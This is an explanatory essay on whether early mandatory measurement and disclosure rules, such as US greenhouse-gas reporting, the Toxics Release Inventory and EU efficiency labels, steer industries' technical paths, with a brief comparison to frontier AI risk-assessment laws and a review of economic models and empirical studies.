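# Do early mandatory measurements steer which technical paths an industry takes?

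## What does it mean to measure first and limit later?

A measurement mandate is a legal duty to measure and report something, with no limit on the amount. Governments often start with one when they have not decided whether, or how, to restrict an industry. From 1 January 2010, the United States required refineries, cement works, power stations and thousands of other plants to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator. The reporting rule did not limit those emissions. Many people in government and industry expected a federal price on carbon to follow, but it never did.

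The expectation was reasonable at the time. Congress had asked for the data in a December 2007 spending law, and in June 2009 the House passed a climate bill centred on cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and firms buy and sell permits within that limit, so that each tonne has a price. The Senate never voted on the bill. Business-school researchers Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell write in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* that EPA's reporting scheme began as preparation for a law of that kind, and a 2009 legal summary in the National Law Review also lists cap-and-trade among the options the data might inform.

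The agency's own account was more guarded. In its rule, *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), EPA presented the figures as an aid to decisions under the existing Clean Air Act and said it had not yet made any of those decisions. It also hoped that reporting itself would lead to cuts, because in its experience reporting programmes make firms more aware of their emissions and so help them find ways to reduce them. By the time EPA published the first plant-by-plant figures, on 11 January 2012, the climate bill had failed and this second hope was the one that remained. The agency wanted publicity to spur reductions, as it had wanted with toxic chemicals some 25 years earlier, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *EPA hopes disclosure leads to greenhouse gas reductions* (2012).

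EPA applied the reporting duty broadly. Cement works, aluminium smelters and oil refineries had to report whatever their size. Glass, steel and paper plants had to report only if their emissions reached a reporting threshold of 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Fuel suppliers also had to report the gases that their products would release when burned. With them included, the rule covered about 85 percent of national emissions. EPA exempted research and development, which matters a good deal for any question about design. The figures describe plants in operation and do not show what a firm's engineers were working on.

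Some limits arrived later by other routes, but most are now gone. In February 2026 the EPA ended all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, along with manufacturers' duty to measure and report emissions (EPA, 2026). In September it repealed most of the previous administration's greenhouse-gas requirements for power plants and proposed to drop the rest (EPA, 2026). Measurement is now in doubt too. In September 2025 the agency proposed to permanently exempt 46 source categories from the reporting programme, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). That document moved the deadline for the 2025 figures to October 2026, and a later EPA notice moved it to March 2027.

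### Filing, publishing and limiting

Measuring, publishing and limiting are separate steps, and in the United States they were years apart. Plants began measuring in January 2010. The rule required their first reports by 31 March 2011, and until January 2012 only the regulator, EPA, could see the results. Public disclosure means publishing the reported figures, not just filing them with a regulator. EPA could publish them because the Clean Air Act generally bars firms from withholding emission data as confidential business information. Other mandates require only that firms file their figures with the regulator.

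A limit is a binding cap, standard, price or ban on the thing measured. A carbon tax counts as a limit, although it sets no ceiling on a plant's emissions, because the firm pays for every tonne whether or not anyone looks at its figures. Under a mandate only to measure, a firm pays for meters and paperwork but not for its emissions. The measurements may still influence what it does, through embarrassment, curiosity or fear of a future limit.

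A technical path is the family of designs that an industry develops and improves, such as diesel rather than petrol engines. Industries tend to stay on a path because suppliers tool up for one family of designs, engineers train on it, and each year's model improves on the last. A small influence early on could therefore matter more than a large one later. This is the reason to measure early, if measurement affects the choice of path at all.

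### Five things that could change

Suppose a mandate does have some effect. The effect could take any of five forms, in rising order of strength.

1. A changed reported figure. A refinery replaces an estimate with a meter, and its total falls while the chimney emits what it always did. EPA foresaw this and made any plant that changes its calculation method during the year explain the change in writing. The agency also allowed flow meters an error of five percent either way, so a small fall may be nothing but noise.
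2. Changed operation of existing equipment. The plant tunes its burners, or runs its worst unit less.
3. A changed menu of products. Manufacturers drop their thirstiest models, or bring forward an efficient one that they already knew how to build. In an industry like cement, where the product hardly varies, the counterpart is a different choice among known processes.
4. A changed direction of research. Money and engineers move to designs that nobody can sell yet.
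5. A lasting shift of the industry's path. Suppliers, rivals and customers build on the new family of designs, and go on doing so even if the duty lapses.

Only a changed menu, a changed direction of research and a lasting shift count as steering design. Other outcomes can still be valuable. A company that runs a bad boiler less cuts its carbon emissions, perhaps within weeks, but its engineers are still working from the same designs. The five outcomes are hard to tell apart because a fall in reported emissions is compatible with all of them. Evidence is also scarcer for the stronger outcomes, since emission totals are in a public database, while research budgets are mostly private and a lasting shift may take a decade or more to show.

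A company can lower the number it reports through an added control or a source change. An added control is a device that catches the harm after an unchanged design has produced it. A source change alters the product or process itself so that less of the harm arises. Suppose a factory makes metal fittings and degreases them in a bath of chlorinated solvent, whose vapour escapes through a roof vent. The law requires the owner to report the kilograms released into the air. Fitting a carbon filter to the vent would be an added control. The bath and the solvent would stay the same, and the solvent caught in the filter would leave the site as waste. Washing the fittings in hot water and detergent instead, or pressing them with a lubricant that needs no degreasing, would be a source change.

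A factory that cuts its air releases from 1,000 kilograms to 100 files the same report whether it installed a filter or replaced its solvent with detergent. The reports would differ only if the factory also had to state how much solvent it used or where its waste went. An industry can therefore improve its figures for years by buying filters, without changing its technical path.

### The cases

The newest mandates concern artificial intelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Laws often define it by the computation used in training, because a developer knows that number before anyone has tested the model. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Testers might give the model a mock company network and record how far it breaks in. The factory example carries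 over fairly well. Software that blocks dangerous answers is an added control. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is a source change and one kind of safer design, meaning an AI system whose training data, way of reasoning or power to act makes severe harm less likely. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming wherever a plant emits it, while a high evaluation score shows only what a model could do. Skill at breaking into networks is also useful to the people who defend them.

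The table sets AI beside the older cases, in order of date.

| Case | What firms had to measure or assess | From | Published? | When a limit followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Toxics Release Inventory | Factories' releases of listed toxic chemicals | 1988 | Yes, every year | In part: a 1990 law ordered standards for many toxic air pollutants |
| EU refrigerator label | Electricity use in a standard test | 1995 | Yes, on the appliance | 1999, minimum efficiency |
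| EU car label | Fuel use and carbon dioxide per kilometre | 2001 | Yes, in the showroom | 2012, average for each maker's new cars |
| US greenhouse-gas reporting | Plants' yearly emissions | 2010 | Yes, from 2012 | No carbon price; standards for new power plants in 2015 |
| EU rules on crypto-assets | Energy use of the system that validates transactions | 2024 | Yes | None yet |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk | 2026 | In summary | None yet |

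Refrigerators went from label to limit in four years and cars in eleven. The American car label is not in the table because a single 1975 law ordered both the labels and the fuel-economy standards, leaving no real interval to study.

### Why the order of events proves little

Emissions from American power stations fell in the years after 2010, when shale drilling made natural gas cheap. The price alone gave power companies enough reason to burn less coal, so the fall doesn't show that mandatory reporting reduced emissions.

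Governments also tend to order measurement when a limit is already under discussion, so a firm may redesign its products because it expects the limit. On a chart of emissions, this anticipation effect looks just like an effect of measuring. European carmakers, for instance, promised in 1998 to cut the average emissions of their new cars, when the likely alternative was legislation, and the label reached showrooms three years later. Cleaner technology may also make a reporting law more likely, because an industry that already has such technology on the way has less reason to fight the law.

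The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group under a rule with the change in a similar group outside it. It needs four numbers. Say that plants under a new rule emitted 100,000 tonnes each on average before it and 90,000 after, while similar plants across the border, with no new rule, went from 80,000 to 76,000. The fall across the border serves as an estimate of what would have happened anyway. The calculation, in thousands of tonnes, is:

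(90 − 100) − (76 − 80) = −10 − (−4) = −6

So the estimated effect of the rule is a cut of 6,000 tonnes per plant. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed alike without the rule, and nobody can observe that directly. The estimate also depends on whether "alike" means by the same tonnage or by the same percentage. The 6,000-tonne figure assumes the same tonnage. The plants under the rule cut 10 percent and the others cut 5, so assuming the same percentage attributes a 5 percent cut to the rule, or 5,000 tonnes for a plant that began at 100,000.

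Sorabh Tomar of Southern Methodist University applied the method to the EPA's programme, with Canadian plants as the outside group, and found that American emissions fell relative to Canadian ones once the data were public. Tomar describes the work in *Can a Greenhouse Gas Disclosure Rule Lead to Emissions Reductions?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The study compares American and Canadian plants in the same industry and year, such as cement producers. It also adjusts for regional industrial output, energy-efficiency incentives and natural gas prices, which deals with at least part of the shale problem. Canadian plants had been disclosing their emissions since 2004, but they can still serve as the outside group because the American rule did not change their duties. If Canada's older scheme was still pushing emissions down after 2010, the comparison would understate the American effect.

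A foreign comparison group does less to separate out the effects of anticipating later limits. The prospect of a federal carbon price mainly affected plants in the United States, so the comparison would count any resulting cuts as effects of the reporting rule. The delay before publication helps somewhat. Plants began measuring in 2010, but the public didn't see the data until 2012. A change that began only with publication would be hard to attribute to the carbon-price bill, which had failed by then, though firms may have expected other limits.

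Some industries have no good outside group to compare against. In AI, for example, a handful of companies build the leading models and sell them across borders, so a law in one large market affects most of them at once. Where a comparison is possible, it covers only the quantity being measured. Four averages in tonnes cannot show whether a company tuned a burner, bought a filter or designed a new kiln. Researchers would need records of processes, products or patents to tell, and few reporting rules require those.

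## How could a reporting duty change what engineers build?

A reported figure can change a product's design only if someone reads it, cares about it and can act on it. That could be the firm's managers, rivals, customers or neighbours, or the government. Each would produce a different pattern of change, which can help researchers work out why a firm's emissions fell.

### Five routes

A reporting duty may show managers something they had not measured. A manager who has never metered a factory's solvent may not know that half of it evaporates from one open bath. Once the law forces a count, the owner can see how much money the factory is losing. Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004), in *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?*, surveyed plants in PROPER, an Indonesian programme that publishes ratings of factories' environmental performance. The answers suggested that PROPER,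 whose only penalty was publicity, worked in good part by giving managers better information about their own plants, though that information might not have been enough without outside pressure.

Reporting duties let firms benchmark, which means using rivals' disclosed figures to judge and improve their own. A cement maker might learn that a competitor emits a fifth less per tonne and send its engineers to find out how. Such copying spreads the best existing design but does not create a new one. Publication may even discourage firms from developing new processes, because rivals can infer something about a process from a plant's figures. Bratten, Cheng and Kleppe (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Corporate Green Innovation*, found that green patents rose after four American states required greenhouse-gas reporting, but rose less at firms with more to lose from revealing secrets.

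Buyers can also put pressure on a firm by shopping elsewhere, investors by selling their shares, and neighbours by complaining to local officials. García, Afsah and Sterner, in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs*, found that firms in densely populated areas responded more to PROPER, Indonesia's public disclosure programme, as one would expect if neighbours matter. The incentive faded once firms had taken the first steps.

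A firm may also treat the reporting duty as a warning that an emissions limit or carbon price will follow. A kiln lasts for decades, so a company choosing one in 2010 had to guess at the carbon price of 2030. An expected limit can justify expensive research, but only while firms believe it is coming. The expectation can also delay cuts, because if firms think the government will hand out free permits in proportion to past emissions, they have a reason to keep emissions high until those emissions have been counted.

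Finally, regulators may use the data to write a limit, since it shows which plants to cover and what the best ones already achieve. The limit then changes the design, and the reporting duty deserves credit only for any difference it made to the limit's date, strictness or form.

| Route | Needs publication? | When change would begin | Who would change most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | No | Soon after measuring starts | Firms that had never measured |
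| Benchmarking | Yes, with comparable figures | After publication | Firms far behind similar rivals |
| Outside pressure | Yes | After publication | Firms whose buyers, investors or neighbours care |
| Anticipation | No | When a limit looks likely, perhaps before any measuring | Firms about to buy long-lived equipment |
| Regulators' use of data | No | When the limit takes shape | Firms that exceed the limit |

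The timing of changes under American greenhouse-gas reporting can help distinguish these explanations. If a plant had metered its gases for years before changing course in 2010, it probably learned nothing from the new rule, and anticipation is the more likely explanation. If it changed only after the data were published in January 2012, benchmarking or outside pressure seems more likely. To distinguish between those two, a researcher could check whether the gap between a plant's emissions and its rivals' predicts the change better than the identity of its shareholders does. When several of these causes operate at once, the dates will be of little help in separating them.

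The routes also differ in how much they are likely to change designs. Learning mostly leads to repairs, and benchmarking to copying. Outside pressure, anticipation of a limit, and an actual limit can all make a bad figure expensive, and companies usually need that kind of reason to research new designs.

### How many people have to care?

A label is of little use to a carmaker whose customers ignore it. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, give this point a precise form. In their model two firms sell equally good products, and one of them can pay for research that would make its version cleaner. Buyers who care about pollution will pay extra for that version, so the research offers an escape from a price war. The firm's best research effort, which is also its chance of success, is

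z = (Δ / κ) × (1 − γ^(−δ))

Here Δ is the strength of competition, κ the cost of research, γ how many times cleaner an innovation makes the product, and δ the strength of buyers' concern. If δ is zero, the bracket is zero and nobody does clean research, however strong the competition. The economists then compared patents from 7,060 firms in the car industry with surveys of environmental attitudes in 25 countries. Firms more exposed to green attitudes shifted their patents towards clean technology, particularly in competitive markets. A plausible rise in both concern and competition had about the same effect as a 17 percent rise in fuel prices worldwide. The study's logic suggests that a label can help buyers act on a concern they already have but does little if they have none, though the study did not test disclosure.

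*Mandatory vs. Voluntary ESG Disclosure, Efficiency, and Real Effects* (Aghamolla and An, 2021) gives the corresponding model for investors (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). A manager privately chooses between a conventional project and a clean one with lower expected profits and less pollution. She may later learn how the project is doing financially and environmentally. Under voluntary disclosure she can publish both results, either one or neither. Under a mandate she must publish the environmental result but can still withhold what she knows about future cash flows. Some shareholders care only about money, while others, the "social investors", also care about pollution. The manager tries to maximise their combined welfare.

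Mandatory pollution reporting leads to more clean investment than voluntary disclosure does, and to more than the shareholders as a whole would prefer. This seems to happen because the manager has to reveal a conventional project's weak point, its pollution, but may stay silent about a clean project's weak point, its cash flow.

In their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Aghamolla and An say that a mandate increases clean investment, without requiring a minimum number of social investors. Whether the mandate is more efficient does depend on that number. Voluntary disclosure distorts investment less when social investors are few, and the mandate serves shareholders better when they are numerous enough. Bratten and colleagues read the 2021 version of the model differently and say that clean investment rises, on average, when the share of social investors is high enough. Some minimum seems necessary on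 either reading, since a manager whose shareholders all ignore pollution has little to gain from a clean record. In the state data, too, green patents rose more at firms where social investors held more of the shares, though the average patent became less valuable.

Investors can also leave, a possibility that Perusset (2025) models in *Climate Disclosure*. In the model, stricter disclosure reduces the money available to a dirty firm, but it also leaves the firm with investors who mind pollution less and give its managers less reason to adopt green technology. Pollution can therefore go up or down. Perusset finds support for both mechanisms in countries that introduced climate disclosure at different times.

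Requiring full transparency from the first day may be a mistake. *Dynamic Green Disclosure Requirements* (2025) presents a model in which disclosure rules that start loose and tighten over time can work better, because mild early requirements help firms get past obstacles at the start of the transition. Some firms change more slowly under such rules, but more firms eventually change.

### From a cost to a direction of research

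In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins distinguish three ways the air conditioners on sale can change when electricity prices rise. Engineers may get better at making air conditioners generally. They may make efficiency in particular cheaper to provide. Or manufacturers may offer more of the efficient models they already knew how to build. Only the first two are changes in technology, because they change what engineers can build, but more efficient models in shops could result from any of the three. Their appliance data gave Hicks's hypothesis mixed support.

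A reporting duty doesn't change the price of electricity, so on Hicks's reasoning it can redirect research only if a bad figure costs the firm money, such as through lost sales, more expensive capital or a future tax. But Newell and colleagues point out that if firms settle for "good enough" until something disturbs them, any shock might prompt them to look for improvements. A new reporting duty could perhaps be such a shock, though it would then speed up invention in general without steering it toward any particular technology.

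Research also builds on earlier research, so a change of direction can sustain itself. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents a model in which scientists choose each period whether to improve clean or dirty machines. When the two do nearly the same job, profit draws scientists to whichever field is already larger and more advanced. Suppose dirty machines are 10 percent better today and all the scientists work on them, improving them by 2 percent a year. After ten years the lead is 34 percent. A temporary policy can reverse this, because once clean machines are good enough, scientists keep working on them after the policy ends. But every year of delay leaves a larger lead to close. If clean and dirty machines are poor substitutes, the policy has to be permanent.

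This model is the best theoretical reason to think that a temporary influence could cause a lasting shift. It supports measurement mandates less than it appears to, because the policies it considers are taxes and research subsidies large enough to change what scientists work on, and an embarrassing number in a public database may not have that effect.

### Why a small push might matter early

Many technologies become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them, which is called increasing returns. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that an economy can then settle on one technology by chance, even if it is not the better one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it.

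*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, gives a simple numerical version of the model. Half the buyers initially value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. They arrive in random order, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, every later buyer chooses it, including those who naturally prefer B. The same is true of B, so each technology has an even chance of winning.

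If bad publicity lowers A's value by 1 for every buyer, B needs a lead of only about 10 adoptions before every buyer chooses it, while A needs about 30. If the penalty lasts until one of them reaches its required lead, A's chance of winning falls from a half to about a quarter. If the bad publicity arrives when A is already 100 adoptions ahead, it changes nobody's choice, because A is by then worth 8 more than B even to the buyers who liked B.

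The same effect appears in costs. Suppose design A costs 10 and design B costs 11, and each doubling of a design's total output cuts its cost by 20 percent. Buyers take whichever is cheaper, so without a penalty they all take A. If a disclosure penalty of 1.5 applies from the start, A's effective cost rises to 11.5 and the first buyer chooses B. A later penalty has to be much larger, because A's cost has fallen as its output grew while B's is still 11.

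| Doublings of A's output before the penalty | Cost of A | Cost of B | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 11 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 5.12 | 11 | 5.88 |

After three doublings, the penalty would have to be larger than the entire cost of A. The early penalty can also be brief, because once B's total output has grown by a little over a third, its cost drops below 10 and buyers stay with B even without the penalty.

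The example assumes that both designs do the same job, that production experience lowers their costs at the same rate, and that making one design does not lower the cost of the other. It also assumes that buyers consider only today's cost and that makers sell at cost. Several of these assumptions are doubtful, and relaxing them can reverse the result.

Waiting is the cheaper policy when A and B share learning. Suppose that, because both use the same parts or the same engineers, B gets cheaper at the same rate as A every time A's output doubles. After three doublings, B costs 5.63, and a penalty of just over 0.51 is enough.

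The early push is risky if the two technologies' costs fall at different rates. If B's cost falls by only 5 percent per doubling, B still costs 9.43 after three doublings. Buyers stay with B because A, which has had no chance to improve, still costs 10, but A would by then have cost 5.12. The push has left the industry with a much more expensive technology, which is worthwhile only if the harm avoided is worth the difference. The gains from adoption may also level off. Arthur (1983) notes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that two technologies can then share the market, in which case an early lead matters less.

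Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the main critics of Arthur's argument, object to its assumption about prices. According to Puffert, they argue that an owner who can see that a technology will be better in the long run can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. In the example, B's owner could charge 9.90 and win without any disclosure. Likewise, A's owner could respond to a penalty of 1.5 by charging 9.40. Puffert replies that such pricing requires foresight, which is scarce when a technology is new. That seems right for early markets, but it also weakens the case for steering, because a regulator in a new market cannot foresee which technology will be better either.

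The size of the penalty matters most. A penalty of 1.5 is 15 percent of A's cost, and publishing a number may not be worth that much to anyone. If it is worth 0.5, A's effective cost is 10.5 and every buyer still chooses A, so requiring the measurement early has no effect.

### Choosing a measure before the effects are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, suppliers and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

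A measurement mandate is easy enough to impose early and produces some of the missing knowledge, but deciding what to measure also takes knowledge. In the 1890s, when steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power the car, a reporting duty would probably have covered smoke, noise and boiler explosions. Hardly anyone would have thought to include carbon dioxide.

Time may also be short. Arthur suggests that petrol gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898. EPA took about as long to get from its first measurements of greenhouse gases to its first published figures. Arthur advises governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset, but warns that a technology's eventual value can be hard to establish. A government that orders measurement because it has no favourite yet may still tilt the process through its choice of what to count.

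### Work that the report leaves out

An incomplete measure can do harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better even when the tests measure basic skills perfectly, because a teacher's time is limited and rewarding one task draws effort away from the others.

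Suppose an extra hour on the measured task is worth 3 to an employer and an extra hour on the unmeasured task is worth 4. If each extra measured hour displaces half an unmeasured hour, rewarding the measured task yields 3 − 2 = 1. If it displaces a whole hour, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and the employer should not reward the measured task at all. But if each extra measured hour makes people willing to spend an extra half-hour on the unmeasured task, the gain is 3 + 2 = 5, and the case for a reward is stronger than the measured task alone would suggest.

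A design team has limited time, so it may neglect harms it doesn't have to report. If a factory must report the solvent it releases into the air but not what its workers absorb through their skin, engineers may choose a solvent that evaporates less but is more harmful to touch. Whether this happens depends on the chemistry, since some alternatives, such as washing parts in water and detergent, would reduce both harms.

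A regulator has less control over the reward than an employer does. An employer who sees teachers neglecting good writing can reduce the bonus, but under a measurement mandate the reward comes from customers, investors and expectations about future law, which the regulator cannot easily weaken. The distortion should also grow with the reward. A firm under heavy pressure over one published number has a strong reason to neglect other things, while a firm that only learns from its own figures has little reason to. The ways a reporting duty is most likely to change designs are therefore also the ways most likely to distort them.

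Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that, instead of weakening the reward, an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention. For a regulator, the nearest equivalents are probably measuring the neglected harm as well or, where nobody can measure it reliably, prohibiting the practices that cause it.

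## Did greenhouse-gas reporting change technology or only emissions?

Emissions at American factories fell by about 8 percent after the government published the figures. Most of that fall probably came from changes in how factories ran, repaired and upgraded known equipment. Some evidence suggests that reporting also redirected research, but it comes largely from years when firms had good reason to expect a price on carbon.

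### After the figures came out

The 8 percent estimate comes from *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar 2023), which gives the full comparison with Canadian plants. Emissions from American and Canadian plants moved together from 2010 to 2011. American plants' emissions began to fall relative to Canadian plants' in 2012, when EPA first published its figures, and over 2012 and 2013 they were 7.9 percent lower than the Canadian trend would predict. The sample excludes power stations, municipal waste sites and all of California, so the result mainly covers factories, refineries, mines and gas fields.

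Neither lower output nor moving production abroad seems to explain the fall in emissions. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement and glass, whose products are expensive to ship. Carbon dioxide per unit of output fell by about 7 percent, almost as much as total emissions. The per-unit figure is less certain, because plants did not report their output and Tomar inferred it from other pollutants. A paper mill, for example, gives off solvent-like vapours in proportion to the wood it pulps, however efficient its boiler is. With the full set of adjustments, the per-unit estimate stays about the same size but is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

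Firms with American plants also raised their capital spending relative to Canadian firms, by 2.5 percent of their assets. For a company with $10 billion in assets, that would be $250 million a year, a large increase to attribute to a government database. Company accounts also include spending unrelated to emissions, and the difference is not significant over a longer period.

The fall was probably too fast to have come from new kinds of equipment, since designing and building a new kind of kiln takes more than a year. Tomar gives the example of an army arsenal in Watervliet, New York, where engineers spent three days fitting a boiler with new sensors and combustion controls, which cut its carbon dioxide by 4 percent. A few such jobs at each plant could account for much of the 7.9 percent fall.

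### Measuring without publishing

If managers learned something useful from their own meters, emissions should have started to fall in 2010 and 2011, before the data were published. Most plants had no greenhouse-gas figures for earlier years to compare against, so Tomar estimated them from carbon monoxide, a toxic gas that comes from the same combustion and that plants already had to report.

On these estimates, emissions did not change significantly while reporting was private, then fell by 11.2 percent after publication. The 95 percent confidence interval for the private phase runs from a 3.1 percent fall to an 11 percent rise, so measurement alone could have produced a small cut, but probably not one of 11.2 percent. The estimates are rough, though. When checked against plants' actual emissions, the carbon monoxide model explained only 42 percent of the variation. Tomar leaves any stronger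 claim to later research.

This is still the most direct evidence available on reporting emissions to a regulator without disclosing them publicly, and it isn't encouraging for mandates of that kind.

### Copying cleaner plants

The best evidence for benchmarking comes from a delay in EPA's data releases. In 2012 a manager could look up rivals' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Tomar ranked plants by carbon dioxide per unit of output against others in the same industry and state. Plants that ranked badly on the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012, while rank on the 2011 figures did not predict cuts after controlling for the 2010 rank. This counts against the explanation that dirty plants were merely drifting back towards the average or catching up as old equipment wore out, because the 2011 rank should then have predicted the cuts better.

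Other results provide weaker support for the same conclusion. The gap between high and low emitters in an industry shrank by 20 percent on one measure and 31 percent on another, but both measures use total tonnes, so a few very large plants could account for much of the change. In a large dataset that identifies only 60 percent of firms correctly, plants whose owners often looked up rivals' financial filings cut their emissions by about 7 percentage points more than other plants. The difference is not significant in a smaller, more accurate dataset.

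Reporting changed technology if it led plants to change their processes. Tomar compared the fuel-burning processes at each plant with those at its rivals, dividing the number that both used by the number that either used. A plant with a gas boiler and an oil boiler and a rival with a gas boiler and a coal boiler share one of three processes, so they score 0.33. Between 2010 and 2013, the scores rose by about 10 percent on average, yet the average score barely changed, from 0.281 to 0.276.

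Scores can rise on average in percentage terms while the average score falls. Suppose one plant's score goes from 0.10 to 0.15, a rise of 50 percent, and another's goes from 0.60 to 0.50, a fall of about 17 percent. The average change is a rise of about 17 percent, even though the average score drops from 0.35 to 0.325. Tomar prefers the percentage measure because some industries have many more processes to choose from than others. But that measure makes the finding depend on plants that had little in common with their rivals to begin with.

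Plants also became 6.3 percent more similar to their low-carbon rivals and 3.4 percent less similar to their high-carbon ones. They may have been copying the low-carbon rivals, but low gas prices in those years could also explain the shift. The process records distinguish boilers by fuel, so a plant that switched from coal to gas to save money would have moved towards its low-carbon rivals even if it never looked at their reported emissions. A Canadian comparison group helps rule out this explanation for the main emissions estimate, but not for the process comparison, because Canada did not collect process data. Plants that moved towards low-carbon rivals also did not cut their emissions significantly more than other plants. At most, these results show that firms chose differently among existing processes.

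### Who the firms were worried about

Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Shares in heavy emitters did about as well as shares in light emitters when the figures came out. None of the 766 letters the EPA received about the proposed rule's section on ordinary fuel burning came from investors.

Politics seems to have mattered more. Plants in states whose senators had stronger records of voting for climate bills cut their emissions by a further 5.1 percent. When a state's senators or their voting changed, emissions tended to change accordingly, and the link was stronger after publication. Tomar takes this as a sign that firms were concerned about future legislation.

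That reading seems odd because the extra cuts did not extend to the same companies' plants in other states. A national carbon price would apply in every state, so a company that feared one should cut wherever cutting is cheapest. Tomar suggests that firms consider how visible each plant is to legislators, which sounds more like keeping on good terms with a particular senator than preparing for a limit. Cuts were not significantly larger in states where more people believed that humans cause climate change, which counts against local opinion as a simpler explanation.

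### Moving emissions to plants that do not report

Tomar's study excludes power stations because they already had detailed reporting duties. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied them separately in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (CSR is corporate social responsibility). Carbon dioxide emission rates fell by 7 percent at power stations covered by the programme. The fall was larger at stations with publicly traded owners, and the economists conclude that pressure from shareholders or the public was a main cause. Tomar instead found larger cuts at factories owned by privately held firms, but gives that result little weight.

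Yang and colleagues also found that companies with plants on both sides of the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold shifted emissions from the plants that had to report to those that did not. The published figures therefore overstated the improvement.

Shifting generation between plants can also distort the comparison researchers use to measure the effect of reporting. A company might have one plant that emits 100,000 tonnes and reports, and another that emits 20,000 and does not. If it moves enough generation to shift 4,000 tonnes of emissions from the large plant to the small one, the large plant's emissions fall 4 percent and the small plant's rise 20 percent, while the total stays at 120,000 tonnes. A researcher who used the small plant as the comparison would find that reporting had cut emissions by 24 percentage points.

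This problem affects emission rates less than totals, because a plant that generates less electricity also emits less. But a company can still lower a plant's rate by idling its dirtiest unit and running a dirty unit at another plant. The benefit to the climate depends on how much of the 7 percent reduction remains across the whole company, which must be less for companies that shifted generation this way.

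Factories may have done some of this too. In Tomar's longer-run data, plants that eventually left the programme had cut their emissions by 33.2 percent, while plants that joined later had increased theirs by 10.3 percent. The obvious explanation is that some plants were shrinking and others growing, but the same numbers would appear if owners had moved work between plants. Either way, a reporting threshold lets a company improve its figures without any engineering.

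### Did firms invent more?

Patents are more direct evidence about design, since a company that files more of them on low-carbon technology has presumably assigned more people to it. Two studies found that green patenting rose after reporting laws, but their findings on the patents' quality conflict.

In *Grow in the Sun*, Chen, Hsieh and Hsu measure changes from December 2007, when a spending law ordered EPA to write a greenhouse-gas reporting rule. They estimated each firm's 2005 carbon dioxide emissions from its carbon monoxide emissions and sorted the firms in each industry into four equal-sized groups by those estimates. After the law, each step up to a higher-emitting group was associated with about 3.5 percent more low-carbon patents. If the steps are equal, the heaviest emitters gained about 11 percent relative to the lightest. These firms mostly hired new inventors who already worked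 on low-carbon technology rather than moving their existing inventors onto it. Firms with close competitors responded more strongly.

The other study, by Bratten and colleagues, covers the earlier reporting duties in Wisconsin, New Jersey, Maine and Connecticut.

| | Chen and colleagues | Bratten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 2007 law ordering a federal reporting rule | Reporting duties in four states, 1993 to 2006 |
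| Comparison | Heavy and light emitters in the same industry | Firms under a state duty and other firms |
| Number of green patents | 3.5 percent more per step up in emissions | 0.734 more per firm each year |
| Value of green patents | Total up about 6 percent per step | Down 4.09 percent |
| Later citations | Up about 4.3 percent per step | Down |

Both studies measure a patent's value by how much the owner's share price rises when the patent office grants it. Part of the disagreement could come from comparing totals with averages. A firm with ten green patents worth $1 million each might file two more worth $500,000 each. The total value rises by 10 percent, from $10 million to $11 million, but the average falls by 8 percent. This does not fully reconcile the results, because total value in the federal study rose faster than the number of patents, which implies that the average patent's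 value rose by about 2 percent.

A better explanation, I think the evidence suggests, lies in what each law led firms to expect.

The federal study found that low-carbon patents granted just after the 2007 law were worth 70 percent more than those granted just before it. Firms had filed the later patents before the law, and the inventions in the two groups were much alike. Investors now expected such inventions to earn more, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the risk of regulation. Patents on other environmental technologies, such as those for protecting biodiversity, showed no such jump.

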